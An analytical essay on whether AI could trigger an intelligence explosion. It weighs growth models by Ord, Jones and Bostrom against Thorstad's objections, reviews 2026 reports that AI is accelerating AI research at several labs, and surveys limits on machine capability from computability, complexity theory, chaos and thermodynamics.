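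The hyperbolic row, the most explosive in the table, could also describe a machine making steady progress towards a perfect score. If its success rate rises from zero by ten percentage points every year, it fails once in every two tasks after five years, once in ten after nine years, and never after ten. The average number of tasks per failure therefore grows without limit as the tenth year approaches.

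Recent models get *r* from a theory of economic growth by the economist Charles Jones. As in Ord's labour explosion, *A* is the AI researchers' efficiency, so doubling it doubles their number. Twice as many researchers usually make less than twice as much progress, because they get in one another's way. Jones represents this with an exponent *λ*, which is at most 1. Another exponent, *β*, represents how much harder each further improvement becomes. If the amount of hardware stays fixed,

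*r* = 1 + *λ* − *β*.

Growth is therefore faster than exponential if *λ* is larger than *β*. With *λ* = 0.6 and *β* = 0.4, each doubling of efficiency raises the percentage growth rate by 15%. If *β* is 0.8, each doubling lowers it by 13%. Whether an explosion happens depends on a fairly small difference between two quantities, both hard to measure.

### Cycles that take time

In the growth equation, every gain in capability starts to help at once, but developers have to design, train and test a new model before it can help with the next one. If *r* is 2, as in the last row of the table, but improvements take effect only once a year, *A* is 6.1 after ten years instead of infinite. It reaches about 16,000 after 15 years and keeps growing very fast, but it is finite at every date.

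Ord calls the length of a cycle the generation time. He proves that capability becomes infinite at a finite date if and only if two conditions hold. His Zeno condition, named after the Greek philosopher's paradoxes about infinitely many steps, requires generation times to shrink towards zero so fast that infinitely many cycles fit into a finite period. His boundlessness condition requires capability to eventually pass every level. Even extremely fast growth in each cycle can't make up for generation times that shrink too slowly.

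Suppose the first cycle takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year and so on. About 12,000 cycles fit into the first ten years, but no finite period is long enough for infinitely many. In one of Ord's examples, each of these cycles multiplies *A* by 2*ᴬ*. If *A* starts at 1, it rises to 2, 8, 2,048 and then, after 25 months, a number with 620 digits, but it is still finite after any number of years.

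In Ord's contrasting example, the *n*th cycle takes 1/*n*¹·⁰¹ years, which is only slightly shorter, and adds only 1/*n* to *A*. The cycles still meet the Zeno condition, because infinitely many of them take about 100.6 years in total. *A* gains about 69 in the first 50 years and 516 in the first 100, then becomes infinite seven months later. Whether a curve has a singularity is therefore a poor guide to how dramatic the growth would be to live through.

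Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology takes decades, while designing a better way to pretrain a model takes months. An AI system might redesign the software around its model in seconds, but it would probably soon run out of improvements if the model stayed the same.

A minimum generation time prevents capability from becoming infinite in a finite time, but growth can still be fast. Suppose the first cycle takes six months, and each cycle improves capability by 10% and is 10% shorter than the one before. If this could go on forever, capability would become infinite after five years. If no cycle can be shorter than a month, the system reaches that minimum after about 50 months, with five times its original capability. From then on, capability grows by 10% a month and roughly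 triples every year, compared with growth of 21% a year at the start.

Ord broadly expects exponential growth at a human pace to speed up as AI takes over the work, settle into a faster exponential, and finally level off. Growth might level off well below any physical ceiling or any limit on intelligence itself, because neural networks, silicon chips and the available training data also have limits. Two intelligence explosions that start from different designs could end at different levels.

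### Thorstad's objections to sustained growth

Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to human intelligence. He disputes the assumption that machine intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate for long enough to exceed human intelligence by orders of magnitude.

His main example of that assumption is a model by Nick Bostrom. Thorstad reports that intelligence in the model takes 7.5 months to double and 17.9 months to reach a thousand times its starting level. About three days later, at 18 months, it becomes infinite. The equation

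d*I*/d*t* = *aI*(1 + *I*)

gives almost exactly these figures if intelligence, *I*, starts at 1 and *a* is 0.0385 per month. We can read the 1 in brackets as a constant effort by people and the *I* beside it as the AI's own effort. The *I* outside the brackets means that each unit of effort achieves more as the AI becomes more intelligent. In Bostrom's terms, recalcitrance falls. People working alone under this equation would double the AI's intelligence in 18 months, and with the AI's help they reach infinity in the same time.

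The result depends almost entirely on that falling recalcitrance. If every unit of effort produces the same gain, intelligence still grows at the same speed at first, but a thousandfold increase takes about 13½ years. If each further step becomes harder in proportion to the intelligence already reached, the same increase takes more than 2,000 years.

Thorstad thinks later steps become harder because researchers find the easy ideas first. Drug companies got more than forty new drugs approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries increased spending on agricultural research by over 60%, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15%. AIs doing research would have some advantages, such as better recall of a large body of knowledge, but Thorstad argues they would face the same problem because it comes from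 the subject, not the researcher.

His example from computing supports his case less than it seems to. Between 1971 and 2014, the research effort needed to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years rose 18-fold. But doubling at that rate for 43 years multiplies the number of transistors by about three million. If AI researchers ran on those chips and multiplied as fast as the transistors did, their numbers would grow far faster than the difficulty of the work. In Jones's terms, *β* would be only about a fifth of *λ*. Drugs and crops are different because progress in them doesn't create more researchers.

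Chip research also needs factories, materials and money, which more AI researchers can't replace. Thorstad thinks some process, such as mining materials or building factories, is likely to hold back the whole cycle. Similarly, an algorithm can become at most ten times faster if a tenth of its running time can't shrink. Such bottlenecks seem a stronger objection than the scarcity of ideas, at least to an explosion that requires new hardware.

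Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources used to produce it. He cites work by Neil Thompson and colleagues, which found that exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. But the gains in chess and Go are measured in Elo points, and a linear rise in Elo points means an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Thorstad invites defenders of the singularity to name plausible measures that show exponential growth, and the odds of winning are an obvious candidate, though they may not measure intelligence better than Elo points do.

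His argument is stronger when he asks what is supposed to have grown. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence were proportional to hardware, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent. On a scale that counts doublings, they would have gained 25 points, and neither figure measures what they could do.

Rapid growth may also stop. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a hyperbola to past world population and calculated that the population would become infinite on 13 November 2026. That date has passed, and a little over eight billion people are alive. But the hyperbola described much of the earlier growth well, and Ord notes that this kind of model can be useful over a large range of capabilities even though it must eventually fail.

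### Scaling laws

A scaling law is an equation, fitted to experiments, that predicts how much a model improves when its developers make it larger or train it with more data or computing power. It usually predicts the loss, a measure of error that falls as the model gives higher probabilities to the words that actually come next. Thorstad notes that the leading laws are power laws, such as

loss = *c* × (computing power)^(−*α*).

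Suppose *α* is 0.05, close to early estimates for language models, and the loss starts at 3. The last column below gives the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model assigns to the right word, treating each word as a single unit of text.

| Computing power | Loss | Probability of the right word |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 5.0% |
| 10 | 2.67 | 6.9% |
| 100 | 2.38 | 9.2% |
| 1,000 | 2.12 | 12.0% |
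| 1,000,000 | 1.50 | 22.2% |

Every tenfold increase in computing power cuts the loss by about 11%, so each reduction is smaller than the last (0.33, then 0.29, then 0.26). Halving the loss takes about a million times the computing power. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, that would take six years. In practice the loss can't fall to zero, because nobody can predict every word that someone will write.

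The same improvement looks different in the last column, where each of the first few tenfold increases adds slightly more than the one before. Each extra unit of computing power still adds less than the last, but how quickly the gains shrink depends on whether we look at the loss or the probability. Neither directly measures how well the model can prove a theorem or fix a program.

Thorstad argues that the growth described by scaling laws is slower than hyperbolic and, on the leading estimates, doesn't even reach the proportionality that Chalmers needs. He adds that bottlenecks are still possible, since a larger model may improve little without new data to learn from. This is a good argument against expecting an intelligence explosion from larger computers alone. It is weaker against an explosion driven by AI research, because a scaling law describes the returns to a particular method, and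 researchers look for methods with better returns.

### A weaker version of the singularity

In *Rebooting the Singularity*, the philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought reply to recent critics of the singularity hypothesis. They describe the hypothesis as predicting a period of rapid technological progress once AI can contribute to AI research. They distinguish weak and strong versions, and argue that the weak version has much better arguments for it and faces weaker objections, but is nearly as worrying for AI safety. They also defend the strong version, using evidence about progress in machine learning and a new mathematical model of the conditions for strong growth.

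Calculations with a constant speed-up support their point about safety. Ord notes that if AI made research ten times as fast and the pace then stayed the same, each year would bring as much progress as a decade at the human pace. The curve would keep the same shape, without any singularity, but governments and safety researchers would have a tenth of the time to respond. Most of Thorstad's objections are to growth that keeps accelerating over many orders of magnitude, so they don't rule out a constant tenfold speed-up, even if a bottleneck prevents anything faster.

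This reply makes the singularity easier to defend, partly by weakening the claim. A decade of AI progress in a year might not produce a machine as far beyond us as we are beyond mice. But we could detect that speedup without a universal scale of intelligence, by comparing AI progress with its past rate.

### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, where a small METR team spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. METR used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall judgement, which Zvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*,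 was that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, though it wouldn't be surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement.)

The figure of 1.9 depends on each index point representing the same amount of improvement everywhere on the scale. If points are easier to gain near the top, the index will rise faster even when research doesn't speed up. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included.

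METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. It tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of it. If the pace has doubled, that suggests that without AI assistance it would have been about 1.2 times the old pace.

Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and might help others go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but found it hard to say by how much.

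Employees' own estimates are much higher. The Indian Express reports that staff who used Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. Overall progress could still have only doubled, which is roughly what would happen if AI made 55% of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged. But people are often poor judges of their own productivity, and METR found the answers hard to interpret.

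OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, a question that is harder to answer carelessly. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. If a team with agents and 60% of its people can do as much as the full team without agents, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. That is closer to METR's estimate than to the twelvefold one, though the choice was hypothetical.

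Google DeepMind found less evidence of acceleration. The Russian technology site iXBT's *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026) describes a company report from October that combined a survey of 12 senior staff with an internal index of 92 tests. The index rose by 0.118 points a month after 1 April 2026, compared with 0.091 before, but this 30% increase in pace was not statistically significant. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to investment and computing power. AI wrote more than 75% of the production code, but about 88% of changes still needed human correction.

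A month later, the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, credited recursive self-improvement for the company's faster progress, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief*. He may have had newer models in mind. The October measurements are better evidence than a remark in an interview, but they can't rule out a modest speed-up, and 30% is the bottom of the range METR considered plausible for Anthropic.

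Together, these reports make it likely that AI is speeding up AI research, at least at Anthropic, by anywhere from a little to about threefold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the company's models had already crossed its early-warning threshold in July. METR also saw no significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, which is some evidence against Thorstad. But METR changed its view of the bottlenecks several times as it learned more, and it wasn't confident in its final assessment.

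Zvi takes the findings to mean that full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away if one naively extends the trend. The growth equations give a reason for caution. Suppose a measure of capability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. Ord shows that if this pattern continued, growth would be faster than exponential but never reach a singularity. A few months of data also couldn't show whether the pattern would continue, because whether growth becomes infinite depends on the whole future of the curve.

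Ord suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times. METR's assessment provides limited evidence of Anthropic's. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training one unreleased model in July, another in August or September and a third in September or October, so they came a month or two apart. If each model helped substantially to build the next, Anthropic's generation time is already short. But training runs can overlap, and each model may have contributed little to the next.

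## Limits set by logic, complexity and unpredictability

Even with short generation times and plentiful chips, machines would face some limits on what they can do. Mathematicians have proved that no computer can do certain tasks, and they suspect, mostly without proof, that many others would take far too much computing to finish. Critics of the singularity sometimes treat both kinds of limit as ceilings on intelligence, but a ceiling would defeat Good's and Chalmers's arguments only if it kept machines close to human level.

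### What no program can do

The halting problem is to tell, for any program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this in every case. If a program called Checker could, someone could write a second program, Contrary, which takes the text of any program, uses Checker to predict whether that program would stop when given its own text, and then does the opposite. Given its own text, Contrary stops exactly when Checker predicts that it won't, so Checker is wrong. The limit applies to people too, because a program could carry out any fixed method that a person follows, and we don't seem to have a better way. For example, a program that searches for a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem and stops when it finds one is easy to write, but mathematicians took more than 350 years to prove that it never stops.

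Kurt Gödel found a similar limit on proof in 1931. Quanta Magazine's *Complexity Theory’s 50-Year Journey to the Limits of Knowledge* (2023) credits his self-referential arguments with first exposing the limits of mathematical reasoning. His result applies to any set of axioms that a computer can list, that covers ordinary arithmetic and that is consistent, meaning it never leads to a contradiction. Gödel showed how to construct a sentence of arithmetic that amounts to "these axioms do not prove this sentence". If the axioms proved it, they would contradict themselves, so they don't prove it, and it is true. Adding it as a new axiom doesn't help, because the larger set has an unprovable sentence of its own. The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose concluded that human minds can do something no machine can, since we see that the sentence is true. But we see this only if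 we know that the axioms are consistent, and a machine that assumed the same could draw the same conclusion. People can also be wrong about consistency. In 1902 Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in the axioms that Gottlob Frege had spent years developing.

Both theorems rule out a single method that works in every case, which is also why no computer can run AIXI. They don't rule out solving most individual cases. A machine that designs machines can't have a test that predicts how every possible successor will behave, but it doesn't need one, because it can build successors from parts it understands and reject any program it can't analyse. Engineers similarly build bridges without a theory of every possible bridge.

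### Exponential search and P versus NP

Most tasks that people care about are possible in principle, but may take too long. Suppose a program plans by trying every sequence of moves, with 30 options at each step. Looking two steps ahead takes 900 checks, and looking four steps ahead takes 810,000. Each extra step multiplies the work by 30, so each thousandfold increase in computing power lets the program look only about two steps further ahead.

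A better method can help more than better hardware. In games like chess, alpha–beta pruning skips moves that can't affect the final choice, and at best it lets a program look twice as far ahead for the same work. But the work still grows exponentially, by a factor of about 5.5 per step, so a thousandfold increase in computing power adds four steps of lookahead, compared with two without pruning.

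The P versus NP problem is, in effect, whether a clever enough method can always avoid exponential growth in computing time. P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. NP contains the problems whose solutions are quick to check. MIT Technology Review's *The 50-year-old problem that eludes theoretical computer science* (2021) gives the examples of jigsaw puzzles and Sudoku. Every problem in P is also in NP, but nobody knows whether every problem in NP is also in P. The Clay Mathematics Institute still lists the question as unsolved, according to Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?*

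The standard example is 3-SAT. The task is to decide whether *n* switches can be set to meet every condition in a list, with conditions such as "switch 1 is on, or switch 4 is off, or switch 7 is on". Checking one setting is easy, but 100 switches have about 10³⁰ settings, and a computer that tried a trillion a second would take 40 billion years. Older shortcuts reduce the work to roughly 1.31ⁿ steps, which brings 100 switches down to half a second but leaves 300 out of reach. A polynomial-time method for 3-SAT would yield one for every problem in NP.

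Such a method would greatly help a machine improve itself, since the machine could find any reasonably short proof, or any design whose merits are quick to check. It would also break most encryption. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) lists bank transactions and nuclear secrets among the things at risk. But a proof that P = NP might not provide a usable method. An algorithm that takes *n*¹⁰⁰ steps runs in polynomial time, yet it needs 10¹⁰⁰ steps when *n* is only 10.

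### McDermott's argument from complexity

Drew McDermott described how shrinking gains from one generation of machines to the next would keep them below a low ceiling. In his 2012 response to Chalmers, he also used complexity against the singularity argument. Planning, design and proof all involve search. If the problems central to intelligence become exponentially harder as they grow, even enormous increases in computing power will make each machine only slightly better at them than its maker.

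The 30-option search shows how strong this argument can be. If today's machine looks ten steps ahead and each successor has a thousand times its predecessor's computing power, the first successor looks about 12 steps ahead, a gain of 20%. Once a machine looks 28 steps ahead, the next thousandfold increase adds only 7%. Looking 1,000 steps ahead, a hundred times as far as the original machine, would take about 10¹⁴⁶² times the original's computing power.

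Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), offered a reply that is consistent with complexity theory. Like Chalmers, they doubted that evolution had brought humans near the limit of possible intelligence. They also listed advantages that machines could have over people, such as more computing power, faster communication, and the ability to copy themselves and edit their own code. None of these advantages requires solving an exponentially hard problem exactly. A machine only has to do better than people, who can't solve those problems exactly either.

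This is a good argument against the claim that complexity caps intelligence near the human level. It is weaker for later generations, which have to improve on machines that already have these advantages. How much complexity slows them depends on whether they need perfect answers.

Computational complexity often doesn't prevent people from finding a solution good enough to use, even when proving it the best takes much longer. On 18 March 2003 the computer scientist Keld Helsgaun found a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden, a problem for which the number of possible routes has about 99,000 digits. His route was 855,597 units long. Eurasia Review recounts that by June researchers had proved that no route could be shorter than 855,528 units, so Helsgaun's was within a hundredth of one percent of the best. Proving that it was the best took until May 2004, fourteen months after he found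 it, and the equivalent of about 85 years of processing on one computer.

Real problems also tend to be easier than the worst case. In 2021 MIT Technology Review listed protein folding among the problems that would become easier to solve if P equalled NP. Finding the lowest-energy shape of an arbitrary chain of amino acids is NP-hard even in simplified models, but AlphaFold was already predicting the shapes of many real proteins accurately. Evolution produced those proteins, and they have regularities that AlphaFold could learn.

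Approximation has limits as well. In 3-SAT, a condition on three different switches fails for only one of their eight possible settings, so setting each switch by a coin toss meets seven-eighths of the conditions on average. Johan Håstad proved in the 1990s that if P and NP differ, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a noticeably better result in every case. A nearly correct answer is also sometimes worthless, as with a proof in which only seven-eighths of the steps are valid.

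### Barriers that fell in 2026

Complexity theorists have found it very hard to prove that problems are hard, so they have relied on assumptions that decades of effort had failed to refute. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems refuted several of these assumptions and also proved some limits that few people had expected to see proved soon. By early December the main limits stood as follows:

| Supposed limit | Status |
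|---|---|
| No program solves the halting problem | Proved in 1936 |
| Multiplying two *n* × *n* grids of numbers takes at least about *n*²·²⁵ steps | Proved in November 2026 |
| The permanent of an *n* × *n* grid, a sum of products of its entries, takes more steps than any fixed power of *n* | Proved in November 2026, for methods that only add and multiply |
| P and NP differ | Unproved, but most researchers believe it |
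| 3-SAT takes longer than 2 to the power *n*⁰·⁹⁹, or any other power of *n* below 1 | Unproved |
| 3-SAT takes time 2ᶜⁿ, for some fixed *c* above zero | Refuted in October 2026 |
| Finding three numbers that add up to zero takes about *n*² steps | Refuted in October 2026 |
| Finding the shortest routes between all pairs of *n* places takes about *n*³ steps | Refuted in October 2026 |

The last two entries are the 3SUM and all-pairs shortest paths hypotheses. In February, *Preprocessed 3SUM for Unknown Universes with Subquadratic Space*, by Kirkpatrick, Kuszmaul and colleagues (2026), including Virginia Vassilevska Williams, still called 3SUM a "long-standing barrier". Eight months later, Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) broke it in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, which lowers the running-time exponent from 2 to 1.9992 for 3SUM and from 3 to 2.9995 for all-pairs shortest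 paths. Anthropic's Claude discovered the algorithm and checked the main results with the proof checker Lean.

Researchers had linked these problems to many others by reductions, which convert one problem into another so that a fast method for problem B gives a fast method for problem A. They had used reductions mainly as evidence of hardness, since B must be hard if A is. But when Claude found a faster method for a problem about triangles in networks, existing reductions turned it into faster methods for 3SUM, shortest paths and many other problems.

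The gains are tiny in practice. With a billion numbers, the new exponent for 3SUM cuts the work by less than 2%, and the algorithm's overheads would probably add back more than that. Halving the work would take about 10³⁷⁶ numbers for 3SUM and a network of about 10⁶⁰² places for shortest paths.

The exponential time hypothesis, or ETH, was a bigger loss, because hundreds of results relied on it. It is the 2ᶜⁿ entry in the table. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, report that the algorithms from OpenAI and Anthropic reduce the exponent from a fixed multiple of *n* to a multiple of

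*n* × log log *n*/√(log *n*).

The factor after *n* shrinks towards zero very slowly. With base-2 logarithms, it is 0.75 when *n* is 2⁶⁴ and still 0.31 when *n* is 2¹⁰²⁴.

Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, worked out how large a problem must be before Anthropic's algorithm overtakes the best older methods. For counting the solutions of a problem with as many conditions as switches, the crossover comes at about 2⁴²⁰ conditions, even after Majdoddin's improvements. The observable universe has only about 2²⁶⁶ atoms. For 3-SAT in general, the estimated crossover is 2 to the power 8.6 billion. Majdoddin also proved that, on a simplified measure of the computation required, no algorithm built on the same general plan can beat the older methods for 3-SAT in general below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ switches, so better constants alone won't make the approach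 useful.

Russell Impagliazzo, who proposed ETH with Ramamohan Paturi, expected no immediate consequences for almost anyone outside the field. The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* also quotes Ryan Williams of MIT, who had long doubted the hypothesis and thought its fall could make computing much more efficient in an enormous variety of settings. Both may be right, because the first algorithm to break a barrier can usually be improved.

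For now, Brunner and colleagues propose going back to a slightly weaker assumption from 1990, the satisfiability hypothesis, which is equivalent to the *n*⁰·⁹⁹ entry in the table. When *n* is a million, *n*⁰·⁹⁹ is still about 871,000, so 3-SAT would be almost as hard as before. They show that many of the limits derived from ETH still hold with slightly smaller exponents, as do some limits on approximation. One example is the problem of finding the 100 people in a large social network with the most friendships among them. Under the 1990 assumption, no polynomial-time method for problems of this kind can guarantee a group with even a hundredth of the highest possible number of friendships.

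Cryptographers depend on assumptions of the same sort. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Mythos Preview found a hidden symmetry in the mathematical structure behind HAWK, a proposed scheme for digital signatures. The symmetry makes an attack faster, but the attack still takes exponential time. Doubling the key size restores the original security, but HAWK then loses much of its appeal, which came from its small keys.

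A November result concerned an open problem in linear programming rather than an assumed barrier. Linear programming finds the best mix of quantities under constraints that are simple sums, for example how much of each product a factory should make with limited steel and labour. Sophie Huiberts reports in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026) that OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm, an efficient one whose number of arithmetic steps doesn't depend on how many digits the numbers have. The immediate practical gain is probably small, because companies already solve linear programs with millions of variables using older methods, which rarely run into their worst cases.

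AI systems also proved new limits. The permanent of a two-by-two grid with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* below is *ad* + *bc*, while the determinant is *ad* − *bc*. For large grids, the minus signs allow cancellations that make the determinant easy to calculate, but the best known method for the permanent of an *n*-by-*n* grid takes about 2ⁿ steps. Aaronson (2026) explains in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic and OpenAI proved on the same day that no polynomial number of additions and multiplications is enough to calculate the permanent. The lower bound they proved is only slightly above polynomial, so the number of operations needed could lie anywhere between that and 2ⁿ.

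The next day OpenAI proved that the exponent for multiplying matrices (grids of numbers) is exactly 9/4. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) was more surprised by the lower bound, which rules out any smaller exponent, than by the algorithm, because he had never expected such a bound to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP. The bound limits how much software can improve. Matrix multiplication makes up most of the computing in AI models, and for matrices 10,000 numbers wide, going from the schoolbook method's *n*³ steps to *n*²·²⁵ cuts the work by a factor of 1,000, ignoring overheads. Further savings can come only from models that multiply fewer or smaller matrices.

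Aaronson had put the chance that P and NP differ at 97%. He lowered it to 95% when ETH was disproved and raised it to 96% after the proof about the permanent. These small adjustments seem about right. The 3SUM algorithm adapts a matrix technique that Don Coppersmith published in 1982, so people could have found the algorithm decades ago. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar ideas with other matrix methods and failed. Human experts' failure to find a better method is therefore weaker evidence that none exists than it seemed in 2025. But the methods found so far make 3SUM and 3-SAT little easier in practice.

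### Chaos

More computing doesn't help a forecaster who lacks the necessary information. Take a number between 0 and 1, double it, drop any whole number in front of the decimal point, and repeat. The starting numbers 0.1234 and 0.1235 are 0.0001 apart, but the gap doubles at every step. After 12 steps it is about 0.41, and one result can't be used to predict the other. Although the rule is exact, forecasting each further step requires knowing the starting number more precisely.

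Systems in which small errors grow exponentially like this are chaotic. Measuring the starting state ten times as precisely extends a forecast by only about 3.3 doubling times, because 2³·³ is about 10. If errors in a weather forecast double every two days, instruments ten times better extend it by under a week, and instruments a thousand times better by 20 days. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that the real limit may be stricter, because errors in small eddies grow much faster than errors in large storms and then spread to the storms. Each improvement in detail therefore adds less time than the last, and even near-perfect measurement might extend forecasts to only a little over two weeks.

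Chaos matters much less where errors grow slowly. The planets' orbits are chaotic too, but errors in their predicted positions take about ten million years to grow tenfold. Averages can also be easy to predict when details aren't. Nobody can say whether it will rain in London on a given day in 2040, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January.

A machine may not need a long forecast if it can keep correcting its actions. A pilot can't predict turbulence a minute ahead but keeps the plane level by making constant corrections. Chaos rules out long, detailed predictions about systems that nobody is controlling, so even a superintelligence couldn't foresee every consequence of its actions.

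### Best possible scores

Some tasks leave little or no room for improvement. Hutter's example was noughts and crosses, where a careful child can force a draw against any opponent. In 2007 a team led by Jonathan Schaeffer proved that perfect play in draughts on the eight-by-eight board also leads to a draw. Chance also limits performance. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time and nothing else about the toss is known, the best possible predictor always guesses heads and is right 60% of the time.

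Improvements to algorithms can also reach a limit. Aaronson describes a new algorithm, with main ideas from OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, for finding the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. Its running time is proportional to the size of the network. No exact method can do fundamentally better, because reading the input alone takes that long. The old method was already close to this limit, with an extra factor of no more than about 4 for any network that could exist.

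Intelligence also makes little difference in a sufficiently lopsided game. A chess player with a king and queen can always checkmate a lone king within ten moves, even against perfect play, and a beginner can learn how in an afternoon. So a machine with far better judgement than ours could still lose if it began with too few resources, or win because it began with more. Smaller advantages are less safe. A strong chess program can often beat a club player when it starts without a knight, and outside chess, the weaker side may be able to find allies or choose a different contest.

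### Knowledge that needs experiments

Faster thinking can't shorten a drug trial that follows patients for five years or speed up the results of a school reform. A simulation could replace the trial only if someone already knew enough about the body to build an accurate one. Genewein and colleagues note that frictions usually slow growth in finite systems long before any mathematical singularity, producing an S-shaped curve. They say nobody yet knows where growth will slow in automated AI research.

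However, better thinkers can learn more from fewer experiments. If one of 1,000 bottles is contaminated, and a test that detects the slightest trace takes a month, someone who tests one bottle at a time will need about 500 months on average. A cleverer experimenter numbers the bottles in binary, using ten digits, and prepares ten mixtures. The first contains a drop from every bottle whose first digit is 1, the second a drop from every bottle whose second digit is 1, and so on. The experimenter tests all ten mixtures at the same time, and after one month the results give the ten digits of the contaminated bottle's number.

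That is an improvement of about 500 times, without faster thinking or better equipment. Greater intelligence could achieve little more here, because nine yes-or-no results have only 512 possible combinations, too few to tell 1,000 bottles apart, and the test takes at least a month.

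## Limits set by heat and energy

Nearly all the energy a computer uses ends up as heat. In 1961 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer showed that some of this heat is unavoidable, because any computer must release a minimum amount for every bit of information it erases. This minimum, now called Landauer's limit, caps the number of bits a computer can erase with a given supply of energy. If more intelligence always required more erasures, the limit would cap intelligence too. But chips use so much more energy than the minimum that they are far from this cap, and heat causes other problems much sooner.

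### Why erasing a bit releases heat

Entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements a system might be in. If *W* arrangements are equally likely, the entropy is *k* ln *W*, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. A bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 has two possible states, so its entropy is *k* ln 2. Erasing the bit means setting it to 0 whatever it was before, which leaves one possible state and an entropy of zero.

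By the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy doesn't fall on average, so the surroundings must gain at least the *k* ln 2 that the bit loses. Heat *Q* that flows into surroundings at temperature *T* raises their entropy by *Q*/*T*. Therefore

*Q* ≥ *kT* ln 2.

At 300 K, about room temperature, erasing one bit of information takes at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Lifting a one-milligram grain of sand by a millimetre takes as much energy as erasing about 3.4 trillion bits at this minimum.

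A box containing a single gas molecule shows where the heat comes from. A partition divides the box in half, and the molecule is on the left for 0 or on the right for 1. To erase the bit, someone removes the partition and slowly pushes a piston from the right wall to the middle. The molecule ends up on the left wherever it started. Its collisions exert a pressure of *kT*/*V* on the piston, where *V* is the volume, so halving the volume takes *kT* ln 2 of work. All of that work leaves the box as heat.

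### Testing the limit

These amounts of heat are so small that nobody tested the limit until 2012, when Antoine Bérut and colleagues used a microscopic bead as a one-bit memory. *A friendly guide to exorcising Maxwell's demon* (2025) describes the experiment. The bead sat in one of two neighbouring traps, which stood for 0 and 1. To erase the bit, the team manipulated the traps until the bead ended in the same one wherever it had started. The average heat released approached *kT* ln 2 as they erased the bit more slowly. *Work as a function of protocol duration for the efficient erasure* (2026) lists later tests that used nanoscale magnets, a single atom, superconducting circuits and a tiny mechanical oscillator.

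*Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025) reviews an experiment that erased a bit using less than *kT* ln 2 of energy. This didn't break the second law, because the memory's two states were different sizes. If the left compartment of the box is twice as large as the right one, resetting a random bit to "left" takes only half of *kT* ln 2. But squeezing the molecule back into the small compartment takes *kT* ln 2, and a computer that writes new random data has to do that half the time, so erasing and rewriting a bit still takes *kT* ln 2 on average.

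In *Thermodynamic Constraints in Dynamic Random-Access Memory Cells*, Shimizu, Chida and colleagues (2025) tested a silicon version of the memory cell that most computers use, which stores a bit as electric charge. This cell is much more like computer memory than beads or single atoms are. They counted individual electrons over 1,998 erasures at room temperature. The heat always exceeded Landauer's limit, even when the cell had effectively unlimited time.

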